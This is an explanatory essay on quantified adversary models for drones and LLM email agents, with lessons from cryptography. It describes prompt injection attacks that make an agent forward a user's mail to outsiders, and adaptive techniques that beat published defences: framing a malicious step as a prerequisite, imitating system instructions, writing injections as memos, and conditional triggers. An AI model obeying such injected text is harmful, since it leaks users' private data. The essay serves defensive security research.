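# Securing autonomous systems against explicit, quantified adversary models

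## What does it mean to secure an autonomous system against a stated adversary?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones and software agents that read someone's email and answer some of it. An attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make it do harm, stop working or give up information. Engineers have broadly two ways to defend against attacks. They can build a defense against each attack they know about, or they can write down what an attacker can see, change, compute and spend, and then argue that nobody within those limits can break a stated promise about how the system behaves. Security researchers call the description of the attacker an adversary model (many papers say "threat model") and the promise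 a security property.

Engineers have long planned for parts that fail by accident, but the probabilities they calculate for accidents don't apply to attacks. If each of a drone's five position sensors fails independently on one flight in a thousand, three of them fail together on roughly one flight in a hundred million. An attacker who can reach three sensors can make them fail together on every flight and choose when it happens.

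### Why autonomy raises the stakes

*Autonomous Vehicle* (Chattopadhyay and Lam, 2018) grades autonomy on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2 a human driver watches the road. From Level 3 the driving system does, though at Level 3 the human must still take over when the system cannot handle the situation. The paper counts a car as autonomous from Level 3 upwards, which is a sensible place to draw the line for security, because from there on nobody routinely compares the car's inputs with the view through the windscreen. A driver whose satnav has a false position will ignore directions into a field because the field is visible, but a drone with the same false position steers by it. The error can then compound, because sensors, computers and motors form a loop in which each wrong movement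 changes the next readings that the controller responds to.

Software agents also run in a loop. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a language model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function the model selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. The report is the March 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. A chatbot under attack gives a bad answer, which a person may or may not act on, but an agent under attack can run code or send private data to outsiders before a person finds out.

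### A drone and an email agent

The first of two recurring examples is a drone that carries parcels along a fixed route through a city. It has five position sensors, including a satellite receiver, and an onboard computer that combines their readings and steers. An attacker might spoof the receiver, that is, broadcast fake satellite signals so that it reports the wrong position. The security property is that the drone stays within 3 metres of its route.

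The other is an agent that reads every message arriving in its user's inbox and can also look through older mail and send messages. Anyone who knows the address can attack it without breaking in, by sending text that the language model will read and that may contain instructions. This is prompt injection, which Vassilev and colleagues attribute to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They list several attacks, including a message that makes the model forward certain emails to the attacker and one that makes it send similar malicious messages to everyone in the user's contact list. A reasonable property for this agent is that it never sends the contents of the mailbox to an address the user has not approved.

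### The four parts of an adversary model

A usable adversary model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has headings for goals, knowledge and capabilities (their word for access), but no separate heading for budget.

They sort attacks by what the attacker wants to damage: availability (users cannot get the service), integrity (the system performs wrongly, in the way the attacker intends) or privacy (restricted information leaks). For generative systems they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. Pushing the drone off its route violates integrity, and getting hold of the mailbox violates privacy. In a fully worked-out model, the attacker wins exactly when the security property fails.

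An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term for adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack around it. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit queries and see the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between, such as those who know a model's architecture but not its parameters.

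Access is what the attacker can control or query. For predictive systems such as image classifiers, the taxonomy covers control of the training data, its labels, the model, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, plus the ability to send queries. For generative systems, it adds "resource control", meaning control of documents or web pages that the model will read while it works. The email attacker has resource control and needs no other access.

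Budget is how much of that access the attacker gets. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation to evaluate fairness on HyperLedger Fabric* (2024), which concerns a blockchain platform, gives the example of protocols for distributed systems, which assume that the attacker can infect no more than a threshold number of participants. Budget should be stated separately because whether a security claim holds can depend on it. For a drone that navigates by five sensors, "can alter sensor readings" describes both an attacker who can alter one sensor and an attacker who can alter all five, and no such drone can be safe from the second.

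Filled in for the two examples, with illustrative figures, the models look like this:

| | Delivery drone | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move the drone more than 3 metres off its route | Get mailbox contents to an address the user has not approved |
| Knowledge | Everything, including how the computer combines readings | Everything, including the model's instructions and any filters |
| Access | Readings of the corrupted sensors | Text of incoming messages |
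| Budget | Two sensors of five, any values, for the whole flight | 1,000 messages, any text |

### A list of attacks and a limit on attackers

Suppose the drone's manufacturer is choosing between two sentences for the data sheet:

- "It detects the spoofing attacks in our test set."
- "With at most two of its five position sensors corrupted, it stays within 3 metres of its route."

If the test set holds 40 recorded attacks, the detection claim covers only those 40. It would still be true if a forty-first attack put the drone in the river. If that attack used only two sensors, it would prove the 3-metre claim false, and the 3-metre claim is worth having because it can be proved false this way. The 3-metre claim also describes where the drone goes, which is what customers and the people underneath care about. Detection is only a means to an end, since a drone can detect an attack and still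 crash.

There are 16 ways to corrupt at most two of five sensors (none, any one of the five, or any of ten pairs), and in every case except "none" the attacker may choose any sequence of false values for the whole flight. No one can test all of these, so the 3-metre claim needs an argument. For altitude alone, suppose that an honest sensor is never wrong by more than 1 metre and that the computer uses the median, the middle of the five readings. For the median to lie above every honest reading, at least three readings would have to do so, and the attacker controls only two. The same holds below, so the median always falls within the range of the honest readings and is never wrong by more than 1 metre, whatever values the attacker picks. This argument does not depend on how the attacker corrupted the sensors, so it also covers techniques that nobody has invented yet. A full proof would also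 have to deal with the other coordinates and show that the motors can hold the drone near its estimated position in wind.

A security claim has this general form: no attacker within the model violates the property, except with probability at most ε. In symbols, with $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of attackers that the model allows,

$$\text{for every } A \in \mathcal{A}: \quad \Pr[A \text{ violates the property}] \le \varepsilon.$$

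The probability is taken over chance events, such as sensor noise or random choices inside the system, and not over attackers. It is easy to confuse with an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. If a filter on the email agent stops 99 of 100 test messages, the attack success rate is 1%. But if the remaining message works every time, an attacker who finds it will always succeed, so ε must be 1 for any attacker who may send that message.

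"Quantified" has two meanings here, and a security claim needs both. One is a number, such as two sensors, 3 metres or 1,000 messages, and the other is the logician's quantifier, "for all". "We tried 10,000 attacks" has a number but covers only the attacks on a list. "Nobody can ever misdirect this drone" sets no limit on the attacker, and is false because someone with a large enough net could do it. *D4+* (2025), a paper on hostile driving, uses both meanings. Its attacker controls exactly one car but may apply any throttle, braking or steering at any instant, except to reverse. The paper writes the attacker's goal in temporal logic, a notation for what happens at some time or at all times. The attacker drives car 0, at the head of a line of cars, and $\varphi_i$ means that cars $i$ and $i+1$ are more than a safe distance apart. The attacker wants $F \bigvee_{i=1}^{N-1} \neg\varphi_i$ (at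 some point, two of the cars behind come too close) together with $G\varphi_0$ (the attacker's own car always keeps its distance from the next one).

Short proofs like the one for the median are not always available. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the unconditional security proofs that some cryptography has, and that people adopt many defences because they appear to work. For the email agent, proving how the language model treats every possible text seems infeasible. A much less ambitious proof would cover the sending function, which could refuse unapproved addresses whatever the model produces.

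### Why a strong attacker covers the weak ones

A proof of security against a strong attacker also covers every weaker one, so the manufacturer does not have to guess who will attack the drone. Suppose the 3-metre claim is proved against attackers who know everything about the drone and control two sensors. The proof also covers someone who controls only one sensor or has never seen the software, because the stronger attacker can do anything the weaker one can by leaving a sensor alone or ignoring the source code. Formally, if $\mathcal{A}_{weak} \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{strong}$, whatever holds for every member of the larger set holds for every member of the smaller. Conversely, a successful attack by a teenager with one cheap transmitter also refutes the claim against a government, which could carry out the same attack.

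This is one reason to assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system, even where that seems to overestimate them. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but say the main reason to study them is to test systems against worst-case adversaries.

Security against a stronger attacker carries over to a weaker one only when it has been proved. If a team with full access to the email agent fails to break it in a month, an outsider with less access and a better idea may still succeed the next day. The stronger attacker must also be able to do everything the weaker one can. Someone who can shift all five of the drone's readings by half a metre is neither stronger nor weaker than someone who can set two of them to any value, so a proof against one does not cover the other.

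An attacker model can be too strong to be useful. The classic strong attacker in cryptography, from Dolev and Yao, can hear, intercept, initiate and synthesise any message. Chattopadhyay and Lam report that so strong a model is considered unrealistic, and that researchers often use "practical" ones backed by experiments. A claim that holds against an impossibly strong attacker also holds against realistic ones, so the main problem is that there may be no claim left to prove. For example, if the attacker can corrupt up to three of the drone's sensors, and three readings agree on one place and two on another, the computer cannot tell from the readings whether the three sensors that agree are honest or corrupted. The 3-metre claim then cannot be guaranteed without another source of information, and the designer must either add one or assume a weaker attacker and say so.

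### Adversary models for vehicles since 2018

Chattopadhyay and Lam complained in 2018 that vehicle security had no well-defined adversary model, which made the designer's work harder. They saw most of the literature as listing attacks on each type of component with a countermeasure for each. They thought this grossly inadequate, partly because whether a weakness matters depends on the assumed attacker. In their outline of secure design, the designer estimates the adversary's capabilities before designing any controls. They proposed describing the attacker by objective, ability to intercept and inject messages, and computing power, but they did not quantify these, and they left attacks on the car's neural networks out of scope.

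Six years later, Yousseef, Satam and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Security*, still wrote of a "critical need for a structured threat model". Their survey covers STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme that sorts threats into six categories such as spoofing and tampering, along with DREAD, which rates threats, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. These help a team notice threats it would otherwise miss. They do not supply the limit that a security claim needs, because a category like "spoofing" covers both one false satellite signal and five corrupted sensors.

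Papers on particular driving systems have gone further, and each defines its own attacker. In *Natural Adversaries* (2024), the attacker may only place ordinary roadside objects, such as bins, billboards and greenery, where road design guidelines allow them, and wins if the car breaks a traffic law. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) assumes an attacker who has the parameters of the car's image model and puts an adversarial patch (a pattern designed to mislead the model) in front of the camera. The attacker cannot alter the patch once it is in place, and wins by stopping the car or forcing it out of its lane. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which studies driving models that reason in language, gives the attacker no inside knowledge. The attacker sends text to the model and sees the reasoning and planned path it returns, but may alter the text only by changing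 capital letters, scrambling words or adding character-level noise.

This is an improvement on 2018, since a reader can tell what each result covers. But none of these attackers has all the abilities of another. Someone who may place a bin by the road cannot scramble the text that reaches the model, and vice versa, so withstanding one attacker is no evidence that a car would withstand the rest. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar complaint about machine-learning security in general, where differing assumptions and methods leave results "routinely incomparable". The driving papers also define their attackers in order to find attacks, and one working example is enough for that. A manufacturer claiming that a car is secure against the same attackers would have to cover every attack they could make.

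## Why do defences built against known attacks keep failing?

Most defences for machine-learning systems are built against attacks that already exist. The designers collect examples, build something that stops them, and report how few still get through. These attack-specific defences usually pass their designers' tests, but then someone reads the paper and designs a new attack that gets past the defence most of the time. This has happened to image classifiers, Go programs and language models.

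### Image classifiers

The pattern first became obvious with adversarial examples, inputs (usually images) altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. One early defence was a second program to detect the altered images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, showed how to get past ten such detectors. Attackers can use the gradient to work out which way to change each pixel, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, showed that some defences seemed to work only because they made the gradient useless. The images that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker could find them another way. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences.

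Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences during this period. They add that the same has happened to defences against other threats, including poisoned training data and hidden backdoors.

### Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the ring. One of the paper's authors learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack works even though robustness should be easier to achieve in Go, where the attacker can only make legal moves and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Learning to resist attacks also shouldn't require a program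 to sacrifice performance on other tasks, since its only task is to beat opponents.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began patching the program by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the patched program against an attacker who can query KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its parameters. The patched program never lost to the original attacker, but when they trained that attacker further against it, the attacker won 92% of games. The extra training took only 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. They also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo keep giving away two stones for no reason. In February 2024 the developers added positions from the newer attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another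 attacker, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

Repeated patching did not fix the weakness. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then training the program to beat it. The final program could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and the ring attack beat that version too.

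The training helped a little, since the final program was harder to attack when it searched more deeply. But most of the successful attacks used the same trick with a different ring, or a different group inside it. A human player who understands the trick finds all these versions about equally easy to stop, whereas the program had to learn each one separately.

### Twelve defences for language models

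In October 2025, Nasr and thirteen colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued that people were testing language-model defences less rigorously than they had tested image defences a decade earlier. Designers mostly ran either a fixed list of published prompts that had worked on some earlier model or a general-purpose attack with limited computing power. The group therefore picked twelve recent defences and tried to break each one with an attack adapted to it. Some of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user, rather than an outsider, tries to get forbidden content out of the model.

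They distinguish three levels of access: white-box, black-box where the attacker also sees the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, and black-box where the attacker sees only the final text. At every level they allow the attacker a lot of computing power and, following Kerckhoffs's principle from nineteenth-century cryptography, knowledge of the system's design. They do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day.

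All their attacks run the same loop: propose some text, score how close it came to working, keep the best attempts, and use them to propose again. They used four versions:

- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the model's internals to choose which pieces of text to swap. This is still unreliable for language, and they tried it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model gets five tries per session, with 32 sessions for each example, and training then adjusts its parameters towards whatever scored well.
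- **Evolutionary search.** One language model rewrites promising attempts, a second grades them from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. The search stops after 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 participants entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers tested each defence with whichever attacks seemed most likely to work, and followed the original designers' tests where they could. The success rates below therefore can't be used to rank the defences.

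| Family | Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on example jailbreaks | 100% |
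| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on example injections | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Over 90% for each |
| Filtering | PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
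| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and looks for tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks with tools such as email. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's designers reported a rate of 2% on the same benchmark.

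The successful attacks were often mundane. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, so attackers presented the malicious step as a prerequisite for that request. Against the trained models, attackers often imitated the system's own instructions. Filters look for text that resembles an attack, so attackers wrote injections in the style of office memos, which a filter cannot block without also blocking many real memos. MELON relies on the injected instruction having the same effect in both runs, so an attacker who knows this can add a condition that triggers the malicious step only in the real run.

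With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted AgentDojo's fixed, standard attack template in every scenario, scoring as well as a perfect defence would have. The evolutionary search then beat it in 75% of those scenarios.

As a group, people did even better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%, even though nobody told the participants which defences they might be facing. The comparison is a bit unfair to the search, which had one run per scenario while up to several hundred people tried. Of the three participants who each attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

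The headline figures also make the outcome look more uniform than it was. With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, and they may well be right, but they did not test this. They also left out defences such as CaMeL, which set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not have worked in most of their scenarios.

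Nasr and colleagues grant that filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attackers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the success rate of the standard attack template from 30% to 0%, and where the search did succeed, it raised the median number of queries needed from 13 to 46. Many people attacking an email agent will presumably paste the same known text into thousands of messages, so a filter that stops them is worthwhile. But PIGuard also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the model completed from 74% to 39%.

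### Retests and new defences

Other researchers have since broken some of the same defences. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code can read a defence's source code, find its hidden prompts and write attacks tailored to them. This raised success rates by up to 50–60% against Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence, DRIFT. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that adaptive attacks raised the share of attacks that compromised one kind of web-browsing agent from 15.9% to 80.6% when SnapGuard defended it. With another defence, DeAction, the rate on that agent rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%, the lowest under adaptive attack of any defence tested on it. DeAction compares each proposed action with the user's task, and it rejected requests to grant a permission more often than requests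 to type something. *PIArena* (2026) finds that even without an adaptive attacker, defences that do well on one benchmark often do badly on others.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. The researchers adapted two standard jailbreaking methods to prompt injection and tested them on 80 AgentDojo tasks. The better method succeeded about 45% of the time against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, but under 5% of the time against GPT-5. Fewer than 2% of the attacks developed on the small model with the gradient method worked when replayed on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A good model can therefore be a real obstacle to an attacker with off-the-shelf tools, but it is less of one to a persistent attacker, since four separate runs of the better method found at least one working attack on up to 30%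 of the tasks.

Designers have also started to test their defences against adaptive attackers, and some results look much better than those of 2025. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests its defence against six adaptive attacks, the most effective of which succeeds 7.5% of the time on one model and 5% on another. *SecPO* (2026), which trains the model against generated attacks, claims better security than MetaSecAlign with no loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

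"Adaptive" covers a wide range of attackers, though. *SecOPD* (2026) compares a new training method with MetaSecAlign under three kinds of attack:

| | Fixed attacks | Basic adaptive attack | Attacker trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| MetaSecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

MetaSecAlign would have looked very good if the comparison had stopped at the basic adaptive attack, which succeeded even less often than the fixed attacks. But the trained attacker succeeded almost as often as it would have with no defence. SecOPD's 9.0% attack success rate is far better, but it comes from the paper that proposes the defence, and a stronger attacker could defeat SecOPD as the trained attacker defeated MetaSecAlign.

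Comparisons between defences can also be lopsided. *RATION* (2026) reuses the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues, with up to 200 agent runs per task, but optimises the attacks only against its own defence, which the paper acknowledges may make the rival defences look safer than they are. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the model. Fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an adaptive attack that they wrote by hand succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this a single data point, from a weak model and one attack template.

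*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) shows most clearly how much depends on the attacker. By then, fixed attacks no longer worked on leading models. Attacks that people had written for a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but that figure also describes a fixed list, because the attacks were made earlier and replayed.

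Kurakin and colleagues built a new attacker from 16 copies of a language model, which work in teams of two, share notes and see each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the target call an unrelated tool. With a limit of 150 queries per scenario, three of Google's weaker models failed every time as attackers against Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, while Argon succeeded against itself in 13 scenarios. With up to 320 queries, Argon succeeded in 34 scenarios against itself and in 90 to 99 against each of the six other models tested.

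All four attackers had the same target, scenarios and limit of 150 queries. Someone who tested only the three weaker attackers would have reported that Argon resisted 100% of attacks. However, the experiment overstates the danger to a real user in two ways. The researchers had switched off the protections that Google places around its models, and the tool calls were harmless, so the target's only reason to refuse them was that its user had not asked for them.

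### Three hundred failed attacks

Defences built against known attacks keep failing because the attacker chooses the input after seeing the defence. Test results normally predict future performance because the test cases and the future cases come from the same source. Suppose the delivery drone flies its route on 300 randomly chosen days and never strays. Its maker can reasonably expect few problems with the weather next year, because the wind, unlike a competent attacker, does not change in response to the test.

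The statistics are simple enough to work through. Say that a company tests its email agent on 300 messages drawn at random from a large archive of known injection attempts, and that none succeeds. If a fraction $p$ of the messages in the archive would work, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$ this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

If the failure rate were 1% or more, this many tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ tests with no failures is $3/n$.

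This calculation is correct, but it is about the archive. Let $D$ be the source of the test messages and $B$ the set of messages that beat the agent. The test estimates

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in B],$$

the chance that a random message from the archive works. An attacker does not draw at random from the archive. They look for any member of $B$ that they can find and send, and it makes no difference to them how rare such messages are in $D$. With 3,000 tests instead of 300 the bound would fall to 0.1%, but it would still be a bound on the archive.

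The undefended GPT-5 Mini shows how large the gap can be. The standard template failed in all 80 of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used. If those are treated as 80 independent tests, the template's success rate is below 3.7% with 95% confidence. The search then succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios. The bound was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the template, and the search had written new text.

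The same reasoning explains why patching works less well than designers hope. Training a model on known attacks removes from $B$ the messages that resemble those attacks, so the success rate on the archive drops. It removes other messages only to the extent that the model generalises. The Go programs generalised so poorly that a slightly different ring was enough to beat them. A test is least likely to reveal this problem when its messages come from the same archive as the training messages.

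Adaptive tests are much better because the attacker searches for members of $B$ directly. A successful attack proves that $B$ is not empty, but a failed search may only mean that the attacker was not good enough, as with the three weaker attackers that Gemini 4 Argon resisted. Nasr and colleagues accept that their own method has this limit, and they think the strongest experimental support a defence can have is that serious attempts to break it have failed.

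*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences with an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from language models over hundreds of rounds, adjusting its strategy to the replies. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The exception was a filter in ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

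If the 15,000 failed attacks were independent draws from the same source as future attacks, the $3/n$ rule would put the success rate below 0.02%. But one automated attacker made them all, basing each attempt on the ones before. Another attacker might get the model to write the secret in a form that the filter does not recognise, and we cannot tell from the 15,000 failures whether such a form exists. A programmer might be able to find out by reading the filter's code and working out which responses it lets through.

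## What did cryptography gain by defining the adversary first?

Cryptographers used to work much as designers of AI defences do now. Somebody proposed a cipher and argued informally that it was strong, and people used it until somebody else broke it. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) say that nobody could measure security precisely in this period, and they credit formal definitions and proofs with changing that. The definitions came piecemeal over about a century, and together they specified what the attacker knows, controls and wants, and what resources the attacker has.

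### What the attacker knows and controls

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of it. Only the key, a short string that the users can change, has to stay secret. An army with cipher machines in a thousand places will eventually lose one, and it can change the key far faster than it can replace a thousand machines. Cryptographers now routinely assume that the attacker has the whole design and lacks only the key.

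In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao defined an attacker who controls the whole network but cannot break the encryption, so a message encrypted for Bob is unreadable without Bob's key.

An attacker who can intercept and alter messages can learn a secret without breaking the encryption. Suppose Alice sends Bob her name in plain text with a secret encrypted for him. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the secret for the sender named in the message and returning it. Zoe intercepts Alice's message, replaces Alice's name with her own and forwards it. Bob then sends the secret back encrypted for Zoe, who reads it. A longer key would not have helped. Encrypting the sender's name along with the secret stops this attack, because Zoe can no longer change the name.

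Because the Dolev–Yao attacker has a fixed set of moves, a program can search for combinations that break a protocol. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found such an attack on a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder had published 17 years earlier. He then used an automated checker to find it again and to test a repair. But the model assumes perfect encryption, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of a break or to choose a key length.

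### A security game for a drone's commands

Since the 1980s cryptographers have mostly written the attacker's goal as a game between the attacker and a challenger, an imaginary referee who holds the secrets. Suppose the delivery company sends its drone commands by radio. Each command carries a 128-bit tag, computed from the command and a secret key that the drone also holds, and the drone ignores any command with a wrong tag. The game goes like this:

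1. The challenger picks a random 128-bit key.
2. The attacker, who knows how the tagging works but not the key, chooses up to $q$ commands and receives the correct tag for each.
3. The attacker submits one command with a tag.
4. The attacker wins if the tag is correct and the command is not one of those from step 2.

The attacker's advantage in this game is the probability of winning. Step 2 gives the attacker more help than they would get in practice, since nobody at the company would tag commands on request. A real attacker might instead listen to the radio for months, or order parcels so that the company sends particular commands. An attacker who gets every tag they ask for can do at least as well as one who uses either method.

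The last condition in step 4 rules out trivial wins, in which the attacker hands back a tag that the challenger supplied. It also means that an attacker who records today's "land now" command and replays it tomorrow does not win the game. A proof about this game therefore does not cover replays, so the designer has to add something like a counter to each command.

In other games an attacker can do well by luck. The usual game for encryption lets the attacker submit two messages. The challenger tosses a coin, encrypts one of them, and asks which it was. Anyone can be right half the time, so the advantage is how far the probability of winning differs from one half:

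$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = \left|\Pr[A \text{ wins}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

These games are precise enough to run on a computer. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can break 191 cryptographic algorithms. A program holds the secrets, answers only the permitted queries, and reruns each submitted attack with fresh secrets to see whether it wins. Unlike most tests of AI systems, this one doesn't need a person to judge whether an attack worked. Each of the five models broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 algorithms that had known practical attacks. Two of them also found an apparently new attack on the cipher SpoC that recovers its full 128-bit key from two queries.

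### Counting time and queries

Many definitions in cryptography are asymptotic. They require that any attacker whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the key has an advantage that shrinks towards zero faster than the inverse of any polynomial. Such definitions are convenient for proofs, but an engineer can't use them to choose a key length. In the 1990s Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, with several co-authors, developed concrete security. A concrete security claim gives numbers $t$, $q$ and $\varepsilon$ such that any attacker who runs for time at most $t$ and makes at most $q$ queries wins with advantage at most $\varepsilon$.

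Take an attacker who simply guesses keys. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ equally likely values, so trying $2^{80}$ different ones succeeds with probability

$$\frac{2^{80}}{2^{128}} = 2^{-48},$$

or about one in 280 trillion. Making that many guesses would take a million machines, each testing a billion keys a second, about 38 years.

The bound on the attacker's advantage also depends on the number of queries. For common ways of encrypting long messages with a block cipher, which scrambles data one fixed-size block at a time, the bound includes a term of roughly $q^2/2^n$, where $n$ is the block size in bits and $q$ is the number of blocks encrypted. Operators can use this formula to decide when to change the key. With 64-bit blocks, the term reaches 1 after $2^{32}$ blocks, about 34 gigabytes, and the bound then guarantees nothing. With 128-bit blocks, the term is $2^{-64}$ after the same number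 of blocks.

### One hard problem instead of a list of attacks

The guessing calculation covers only one attack. To cover every attacker within the budget, cryptographers use a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the system into a solution to a well-studied problem. If nobody can solve that problem, no attack within the budget can succeed.

Michael Rabin's encryption scheme of 1979 has an unusually simple one. The public key is a number $N$, the product of two large secret primes, and the sender encrypts a message $m$ as $m^2 \bmod N$, the remainder when $m^2$ is divided by $N$. Suppose an attacker has some method of recovering random messages, which means finding square roots modulo $N$. Then anybody can use the attacker to factor $N$:

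1. Pick a random number $r$ and give the attacker $r^2 \bmod N$.
2. The attacker returns some $s$ with the same square, so $N$ divides $r^2 - s^2 = (r-s)(r+s)$.
3. If $N$ divides neither $r-s$ nor $r+s$, each contains one of the primes, and the greatest common divisor of $r-s$ and $N$ is a factor of $N$.

With $N = 77$ and $r = 10$, the attacker receives 23, the remainder when $r^2 = 100$ is divided by 77. Suppose the attacker returns 32, whose square also leaves 23. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, a factor of $N$. Almost every square has four roots modulo $N$ and the attacker cannot tell which one was $r$, so this method finds a factor half the time.

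Like the median argument for the drone's altitude, this argument does not depend on the attacker's method, so it needs no list of attacks. Mathematicians have not proved that factoring is hard, but the remaining uncertainty now concerns one public problem that many people have tried to solve for decades. Each failed attempt to factor large numbers is evidence that every system whose security reduces to factoring is secure.

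The reduction also shows why a security claim must state which queries the attacker may make. Rabin's scheme is as hard to break as factoring if the attacker cannot request decryptions, but it is insecure if they can. An attacker who can have the key's owner decrypt one number of their choice, and see the result, can follow the same three steps using that result as the square root. This gives them an even chance of factoring $N$, which would let them read every message.

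Reductions usually lose something on the way. Rabin's loses a factor of 2, but others have to guess in advance which of the attacker's queries will matter, and with $2^{40}$ queries that guess is right only once in $2^{40}$ attempts. If the reduction loses a factor $L$, the guarantee is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{system}} \le L \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{problem}}.$$

Suppose no attacker within the budget can solve the hard problem with probability above $2^{-60}$. If the proof loses a factor of $2^{40}$, it guarantees only that the system fails with probability at most $2^{40} \times 2^{-60} = 2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. If 10,000 drones with separate keys each face such an attacker, the proof allows up to a 1% chance that somebody forges a command to at least one of them. Actual attacks may succeed less often than this. The formula shows the designer how large the shortfall is, whether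 they make it up with a tighter proof or a longer key.

Proofs can be wrong. In work by Fluri and colleagues, one of the models found an attack that exposed an error in the published security proof of the encryption scheme KINDI.

### A security game for AI systems

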